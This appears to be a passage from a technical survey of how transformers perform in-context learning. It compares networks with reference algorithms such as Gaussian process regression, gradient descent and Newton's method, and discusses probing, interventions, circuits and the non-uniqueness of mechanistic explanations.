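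The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that prompting a text-trained model is equivalent to fine-tuning it. The regression results from earlier sections don't support the claim either, because the gradient descent in those experiments fits a small linear model and does not update the transformer. As Deutch and colleagues point out, the two literatures use the same name for very different algorithms. It is still unknown whether language models run gradient descent on some small internal model. Shen and colleagues partly tested this in experiments with single value matrices, but they could not search every subset of the weights. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), still lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to explain within a single framework.

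### Gaussian process regression as the reference

On numerical tasks, language models can be compared with algorithms that have explicit formulas. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Vacareanu and colleagues that language models can equal or outperform traditional regression methods when given examples. It also notes that number tokens do not directly encode numerical distance. If each digit is a token, 1.99 and 2.00 differ in every digit, while 2.00 and 9.00 differ in only one. An experimenter should therefore convert the model's output to a number before measuring its distance from an algorithm's prediction.

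*Variable names provide priors* (2026) attributes some of the language models' efficiency with small datasets to the variable names in the prompt. Ordinary regression ignores these names, so a fair comparison needs either neutral names or a reference algorithm that includes the same prior knowledge.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses neutral names. Akata and colleagues drew random functions from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Some kernels produce smooth curves and others jagged ones. If the kernel is known, Gaussian process regression gives the posterior mean. The researchers gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy examples and asked for the next value.

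The models' errors generally approach those of Gaussian process regression and stay well below the expected error of copying the nearest example's label. The nearest-neighbour comparison is less demanding than it appears, because a model can beat that rule without learning anything about the shape of the function. Akata and colleagues report a variance of 0.001 for the functions and 0.001 for the noise, which gives an expected absolute error of 0.036 for always predicting zero and 0.025 for knowing the function exactly. Copying the label of an example with exactly the same input also gives 0.036, because both labels contain noise, and copying from a more distant input is worse. The average of the labels in the prompt would be a useful additional reference.

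For some jagged functions and small numbers of examples, the models have lower error than Gaussian process regression. No method can beat the correct posterior mean on average here, so this must be due to either sampling noise or a mismatch between the reference and the data. Results vary between model families. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion parameters occasionally beat the nearest-neighbour rule, and the Mistral models performed very poorly.

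Akata and colleagues also ask which kernel best describes the language models' predictions. Each kernel gives a normal distribution for the next value, and they compute the likelihood of the model's prediction under that distribution. With one input variable, the most jagged kernel scores highest. But when they replace the language model with Gaussian process regression using a smooth kernel, the jagged kernel still scores higher than the smooth kernel that produced the predictions.

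This happens because jagged kernels give wider distributions. Suppose a prediction is 0.1 from the smooth kernel's mean, where the variance is 0.001, and 0.2 from the jagged kernel's mean, where the variance is 0.1. The log-likelihoods are −2.5 and 0.03, so the jagged kernel fits better although its mean is twice as far away. Akata and colleagues reduce the problem by adding the same extra variance to every distribution, after which smoother kernels fit better in some cases. Measuring the squared distance to each kernel's mean, as SPD does, would avoid the problem, because a predictor that used one of the kernels would be at distance zero from that kernel's mean.

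Bayesian methods also have properties that researchers can test without choosing a kernel. Akata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Falck, Wang and Holmes that language models violate one of these, the martingale condition. The condition applies to independent examples from a fixed but unknown source. If a model draws an extra example from its own predictions and adds it to the prompt, its next prediction must stay the same on average. A model that fails this condition by a wide margin cannot be close to any Bayesian predictor for such examples, whatever the predictor's prior.

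## What agreement shows about the mechanism, and what evidence from inside adds

A failed behavioural test can exclude a whole family of algorithms, but a passed test does not by itself show which algorithm a network is running. If the network's predictions match those of ridge regression, they also match those of every other procedure that computes the same function, including both ways of calculating the ridge weights by hand. To infer the mechanism from the outputs, we need the further premise that no other procedure the network could be running has the same outputs.

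Disagreement between a network and a proposed algorithm counts against the proposal only on inputs that the proposal covers, and it refutes only the claim that the algorithm describes the whole computation. For example, a network that runs OLS on every prompt and then clips the result can make predictions far from those of OLS.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists faced this problem when they began using computer programs as models of thought. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. An SPD of zero establishes weak equivalence on the distribution used to measure it.

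Strong equivalence depends on which operations count as basic. A textbook program for ridge regression may treat matrix inversion as a single operation. A transformer has no such operation, so we can compare it with the program only after deciding which groups of its additions, multiplications and softmaxes make up one step.

Pylyshyn looked for evidence of strong equivalence in the resources a process uses. If people take longer on exactly the problems where a program needs more steps, that supports the program as a model of their thinking. A transformer applies the same number of layers to easy and hard regression problems, so the evidence has to come from its intermediate layers rather than its response times.

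Akyürek and colleagues place their comparison of outputs at Marr's computational level, and the distances they measured support only weak equivalence. Yet they conclude that transformers "empirically implement this range of algorithms". This is correct in their own sense of "learning algorithm", but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about the steps inside the network.

### What depth and width rule out

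A network's architecture limits which procedures it can run. For linear attention, we can calculate this limit. Each layer adds to every position a sum of products of three factors (the query, key and value vectors), each a linear function of the layer's input. If that input is a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt, the layer can at most triple its degree, so L layers can reach at most degree 3ᴸ.

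One step of gradient descent from zero multiplies a label, a training input and the query point, which gives degree 3. Each further step brings in another factor of XᵀX, of degree 2, so the prediction after k steps has degree 2k + 1. An exact match therefore requires

2k + 1 ≤ 3ᴸ.

One layer can compute at most one step, two layers at most four, and five layers at most 121. This limit is strict for a single layer, but it allows a great many procedures with five. It doesn't apply to ordinary transformers, because softmax attention and feed-forward blocks are not polynomials.

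Explicit constructions are a poor guide to what a network cannot do. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier construction by Giannou and colleagues that uses 13 layers for each iteration of Newton's method, but the construction Fu and colleagues give uses only one. Anyone who had taken 13 layers as the minimum would have concluded that a 12-layer network could not run Newton's method.

The width needed for Newton's method is just as easy to misjudge, because a network doesn't have to store the whole d × d matrix M at one position. When d = 20, M has 400 entries, and a network with a hidden size of 64 cannot store 400 separate numbers at one position. In Fu and colleagues' construction, the position of each training input xₜ holds xₜ and the vector Mxₜ, and attention updates all the Mxₜ vectors together. This still takes 40 numbers per position. Their trained networks can imitate OLS with a hidden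 size of 32, so those networks must store their intermediate results in some other way.

### Decoding intermediate quantities

A probe is a small auxiliary network that researchers train to recover a chosen quantity from the hidden states of a frozen network. Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer for four-dimensional regression, training probes to recover Xᵀy, which both gradient descent and the usual ridge formula need early on, and the minimum-norm OLS weight vector. Each probe averages the hidden vectors at all positions, using learned proportions that are the same for every prompt, and passes the result to a linear map or a two-layer network.

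The probes recover Xᵀy accurately from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12, the same order in which the textbook formulas produce them. They read both mostly from the position of the latest label or, with more than four examples, about equally from the later label positions. The two-layer probe does better than the linear one, so the network encodes both quantities nonlinearly, unlike the hand-built networks in the same paper.

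Two results suggest that the probes don't compute the target themselves from the raw examples. The probes do badly on the input layer, where the raw examples are all present. They also recover Xᵀy much less well from a control network whose training prompts all had the same true weights, so that it had nothing to learn from the examples.

Evidence from inside a network can distinguish between procedures whose outputs are identical. For example, ridge regression can be computed in two ways that always give the same predictions. The usual formula uses Xᵀy, while a shortcut that works with one coefficient per example uses the matrix XXᵀ and never forms Xᵀy. If a network relied on Xᵀy, that would favour the usual formula over the shortcut.

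However, the two targets are similar. Without noise, Xᵀy equals XᵀXw, and with many standard normal inputs XᵀX is close to n times the identity matrix. A probe that could recover only the true weights w would therefore explain n/(n + d + 1) of the variance of Xᵀy, which is 89% for 40 examples in four dimensions. A probe that could recover only Xᵀy would explain the same share of the variance of w. High accuracy on one target is therefore weak evidence that the network represents it separately from the other. The difference in depth helps, because a probe that found Xᵀy only through the finished weights could not succeed five layers before the weights appear.

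Even a perfect probe does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Suppose layer 7 writes Xᵀy into coordinates that no later layer reads. The probe would recover Xᵀy exactly, but deleting it would not change any prediction. To show that a network uses its stored weights, an experimenter would have to replace them with the weights from another prompt and check that the predictions change to match. Akyürek and colleagues call their probing evidence preliminary.

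### Comparing the weights of the network

A single layer of linear attention has few enough parameters to compare directly with a construction. Von Oswald and colleagues began by choosing parameters by hand so that one layer takes one step of gradient descent. In their prompts, each position holds an input together with its label, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the last position holds the query point with a zero in the label's place. The layer subtracts from the label entry at each position j the amount

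t Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the examples and t is the step size. The last label entry then holds the prediction of one gradient step from zero with its sign reversed, and the output layer reverses it again. At the other positions, the label entries hold whatever the step has not yet explained. The next step needs exactly these leftovers, so K such layers take K steps.

In the earlier example, the single input is (1, 2), its label is 5, the query is (1, 0) and t = 1/10. The input's dot product with itself is 5, and its dot product with the query is 1.

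| After layer | Label entry of the example | Prediction at the query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.875 |

These are the predictions of ordinary gradient descent after one, two and three steps. But its intermediate weight vectors, such as (0.5, 1), do not appear at any position, because the network changes the labels instead of storing and updating weights for the task as a textbook program does. A researcher who probed a single position for the weights could wrongly conclude that the network was not running gradient descent.

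Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a layer from scratch on ten noise-free examples with ten-dimensional inputs. They compared it with a gradient step, using the step size that gave the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 validation tasks, the two agreed very closely in their predictions and in the length and direction of their sensitivities. The agreement held over a wide range of training settings. But the researchers warn that the underlying algorithms could still differ, and they ran three further tests.

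The first test averages the trained parameters with the hand-built ones. Two networks can compute the same function with different parameters, but averaging those parameters usually produces a network that computes a different function. For example, if a layer's output depends only on the product of two numbers, (1, 1) and (4, 1/4) are equivalent, but their average, (2.5, 0.625), has a product of about 1.56. The attention layer's parameters can also differ in scale, since multiplying one of its matrix products by a constant and dividing another by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. After correcting for scale, the researchers found that the trained parameters, the hand-built ones and their average all had the same loss. The trained and hand-built parameters also visibly matched.

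The second test changed the range of the inputs or the size of the true weights. In both cases, the trained layer had the same error as the gradient step, and both got worse quickly outside the training range. Changing the inputs is the more demanding test, because if the true weights are α times as large, the squared error is α² times as large for any method whose predictions are proportional to the labels.

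The third test applies the trained layer to its own output several times. The training loss covered only the query's prediction after a single pass. With the same damping factor in both, repeating the layer reduced the loss exactly as repeating gradient steps did.

Together these tests make a strong case that the layer runs one step of gradient descent. The case is strong partly because a single linear layer can do little else. Mahankali and colleagues also proved, for a closely related setting, that such a layer does best by taking one gradient step.

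Networks with more layers no longer match plain gradient descent. A network that applies one trained layer twice does better than two gradient steps, and its alignment with gradient descent falls during training. Von Oswald and colleagues restored the match with GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also replaces each input x with (I − γXᵀX)x at each step, where γ is a single tuned parameter.

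For example, suppose XᵀX has eigenvalues 10 and 1. A single gradient step must leave at least 9/11 of the error in one of the two directions, because a step size that suits one is wrong for the other. The replacement changes each eigenvalue s to s(1 − γs)². With γ = 0.07, the eigenvalues become 0.90 and 0.86, which are close enough that a single step can remove about 98% of the error in both directions.

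The averaging test still works for the repeated layer. For a network with five different layers, the researchers had to tune a step size and a γ for each layer, ten parameters in all. The outputs then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and hand-built parameters raised the loss. A better correction for equivalent parameters might fix this, but the researchers left finding one to later work. Until someone does, the evidence for the five-layer network comes from its outputs.

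Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on prompts that put inputs and labels at separate positions, as most other experiments do. The network matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before its loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next position. They take this as evidence that the first layer copies each label next to its input and the second performs the gradient step. The number of layers therefore doesn't reliably indicate the number of steps.

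Softmax attention raises a problem that no comparison of parameters can solve. For inputs of length 1, Dragutinović and colleagues derive a layer that scores the classes by the vector

c Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(b xᵢ·x′) / Σⱼ exp(b xⱼ·x′),

where yᵢ has a 1 for the class of example i and zeros elsewhere, and b and c are constants. They interpret this as one gradient step for a classifier based on a Gaussian kernel, with a learning rate that depends on the examples and the query. It is also a weighted vote, in which each example votes for its own class and examples closer to the query count for more. Both descriptions have the same outputs and the same intermediate quantities, so no experiment could decide between them. They differ only in whether we call the denominator part of a learning rate or part of an average.

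### Matching layers to steps

Large transformers have too many parameters for this kind of comparison, but researchers can still compare the predictions available at each layer with the successive steps of an algorithm. In Fu and colleagues' 12-layer network, each middle layer makes about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Matching an algorithm at several depths is a stricter test than matching its output alone, because gradient descent and Newton's method both end at the OLS prediction but approach it at different rates.

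The readouts in this comparison avoid the main weakness of flexible probes, which can compute the prediction themselves. Each readout is a linear function of the hidden vector at the query's position, so it cannot multiply stored weights by the query. The network must therefore already have computed something close to the prediction by that layer. But Fu and colleagues trained each readout to predict the labels, and the network's next layer may use different information from the same vector.

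Some layers make progress that would take gradient descent hundreds of steps, so Fu and colleagues conclude that those layers do something more sophisticated than gradient descent. This inference from a layer's limited computation is reasonable, because nobody has shown how one layer could perform hundreds of separate steps. Conjugate gradient and limited-memory BFGS, which use only part of the curvature information, also converge more slowly than the transformer.

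The case for Newton's method itself is weaker. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run k iterations in k + 8 layers, with three layers to set up the computation and five to read out the answer. Their 12-layer network could run only four iterations this way, but it performs about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method. The proof also uses a different form of attention, in which every position can attend to the whole prompt. The proof shows that a transformer can run Newton's method, but the trained network must be doing something else.

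The degree of the polynomials supports the same conclusion. Each Newton iteration roughly doubles the highest power of XᵀX, so three iterations multiply it by about eight, while a layer of linear attention can at most triple the degree. A layer that matches three iterations must therefore either rely on its softmax and feed-forward block or reach similar predictions by a different, lower-degree formula, and the readouts do not show which.

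Fu and colleagues claim only a match with some second-order method, and they mention a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly. Gradient descent and Newton's method are therefore less distinct than one would expect from their names. GD++ is a kind of gradient descent, but it uses XᵀX to change the inputs in a way that corrects for curvature, which plain gradient descent does not do.

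### Interventions in small transformers

An intervention changes an intermediate quantity and measures the effect on the output. Unlike a probe, it can show that a network uses information. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* combines interventions with a comparison of outputs. It studies two-layer transformers trained on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

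The four reference predictors in that study differ in what they count and how they use the counts. Two count how often each state occurs, and two count transitions between neighbouring states. In the sequence A B A C A B A, state counts give A a probability of 4/7 as the next state. Transition counts give B a probability of 2/3, because two of the three earlier As were followed by B. Within each pair, one predictor generalises by using the counts directly. The other memorises, using the counts to work out which of the K training chains produced the sequence and then applying that chain's stored table.

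With many chains, the researchers could not distinguish the two predictors that count states by their outputs. Attention patterns did not help, since the first layer attends broadly over the whole sequence in both cases. The researchers found the difference by replacing the information passing along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the output changed. The current state has almost no effect in the generalising network, while the memorising network combines it with the state counts to look up a stored table.

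The two predictors that count transitions correspond to more distinctive circuits. In the generalising network, the first layer attends to the previous state, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed them. This circuit is called an induction head. In the memorising network, the second layer instead averages information from all neighbouring pairs into a single "task vector" that identifies the chain. When the researchers took this vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network processed another chain's sequence, the network predicted with the first chain's table. The probes for regression weights lack this kind of replacement test.

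The circuits are simplified descriptions. A network keeps much of its performance when restricted to its traced connections, but only after minor changes to the circuit. The trained induction circuit also runs mainly through a feed-forward block that an induction head does not need.

The researchers report that, with suitable dimensions, a simplified model of the memorising circuit can also generalise optimally. Two networks could therefore both match the best generalising predictor, one by using an induction head and the other by averaging over pairs. SPD, or any other distance between outputs, would then be zero even though their mechanisms differ.

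Knowledge of the circuits also led to predictions about training. Networks switched from memorising to the induction circuit at about 94 chains. The researchers suspected a race between the two circuits, so they slowed the learning of the induction circuit without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Slowing the learning of one circuit would not change the predictors' losses or program sizes in the formula that Wurgaft and colleagues use to forecast similar transitions, so the formula could account for that shift only through its fitted constants.

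### A circuit in pretrained language models

Similar interventions are possible in pretrained language models. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) study Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts that label sentences with invented words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints. They move activations between prompts that differ in only one place and measure the difference, in nats, between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect labels.

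In attention, a position's key determines how much other positions attend to it, and its value determines what they copy from it. Exchanging the two labels throughout a prompt reduces Qwen's preference for the original answer by 7.18 nats. Transferring only the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 produces 86% of this effect. Replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class reduces the preference by 2.87 nats, of which the keys at the label positions account for 2.35. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changes the preference by only 0.08 nats. Each label's position therefore stores the label in its value and the class of the preceding sentence in its key.

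When the model reaches the query, attention heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the stored keys and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao checked this by replacing the outputs of selected heads with their averages. Removing 20 of these heads together in this way raises the loss by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers barely raises it. But removing any one of the selected heads alone raises the loss by at most 0.09 nats, so someone testing heads one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered much.

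The circuit also explains behaviour that no standard reference algorithm would predict. The model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% of the time with six. A rule that copied the label of the matching class would need only one example per class. Gao and Gao trace the difference to a signal that indicates whether any label has appeared twice. Without it, the heads that copy labels attend mostly to the first position in the prompt and copy nothing useful. Artificially adding the signal makes them attend less to that position relative to the matching labels, while random changes of the same size have little effect.

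The heads that copy labels favour recent examples, while another group of heads lowers the model's preference for whichever label came last. These biases partly cancel, so on average the order of the examples has little effect on the model's preference. Averaged outputs alone would suggest a procedure that ignores order, even though both groups of heads respond to it. On half of the individual prompts, however, reordering the examples moves the preference by more than one nat.

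Gao and Gao found that all three models use the same algorithm of storing, matching and copying, but different heads fill each role. The signal for repeated labels also varies in strength between models. With four examples and no repeated label, Qwen answers with one of the labels on 10% of prompts and Llama does so on 67%.

A model of the mechanism can fail on new prompts, just as a match between outputs can. For each head, the researchers fitted a formula with three constants for its attention to the matching labels. The formula fits 127 of 140 heads in Qwen to within 0.1 on prompts with twelve examples, and predicts attention fairly well when each class has only one example. But with 18 examples the median error was 0.15, about twice the limit they had set in advance, because a head's total attention to the matching labels hardly grows as more of them are added.

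These results do not settle whether the model learns by gradient descent. The heads copy labels in proportion to how well the stored class matches the query, which resembles the weighted vote that Dragutinović and colleagues interpret as a kernel gradient step. That interpretation could also apply to this circuit, but it would not cover the repeated-label signal or the heads that oppose the latest label.

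### Whether a mechanism has a unique description

Evidence from inside a network may also fit more than one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to enumerate a large set of explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. One takes "A or B" and excludes "A and B", while another combines "A but not B" with "B but not A". They produce the same final outputs but different intermediate values.

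One of the two usual ways to look for a mechanism is to find a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour on its own, then work out what each neuron in that part represents. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of the XOR network that reproduce its outputs perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.3 when exactly one input is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if we count activations above 0.1 as "true", but "and" if we count only those above 0.6. These choices multiply across the neurons in a circuit.

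The other way is to start from a proposed algorithm and look for its intermediate values inside the network. To test a match by intervention, the experimenter sets an intermediate value of the algorithm to what it would have been for another input, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to locate them in the network that pass this test perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm. These interventions therefore did not single out an algorithm either.

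The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from parts of the network, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Selecting for simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one.

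Some of this ambiguity comes from the task. XOR has only four input combinations, so different gates can easily fit an intermediate value in every case. In regression, a proposed quantity such as Xᵀy must take the right numerical value on endlessly many prompts, so an accidental match is much less likely. A flexible probe weakens this test by allowing almost any encoding of those numbers. Consistent with the task's role, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained one network to compute up to four different gates at once, since each neuron then had more to compute.

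A richer task does not always remove the problem. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell images of the digits 0 and 1 apart, and examined only its last few layers. They found 3,209 parts there that reproduce the outputs. Some of these may not be true rivals, because a network can contain several parts that can each do the task alone.

Whether the lack of a unique explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. For someone who wants the true mechanism, the paper suggests stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results on toy networks may not carry over to large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to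 disappear at larger scales has to show why.
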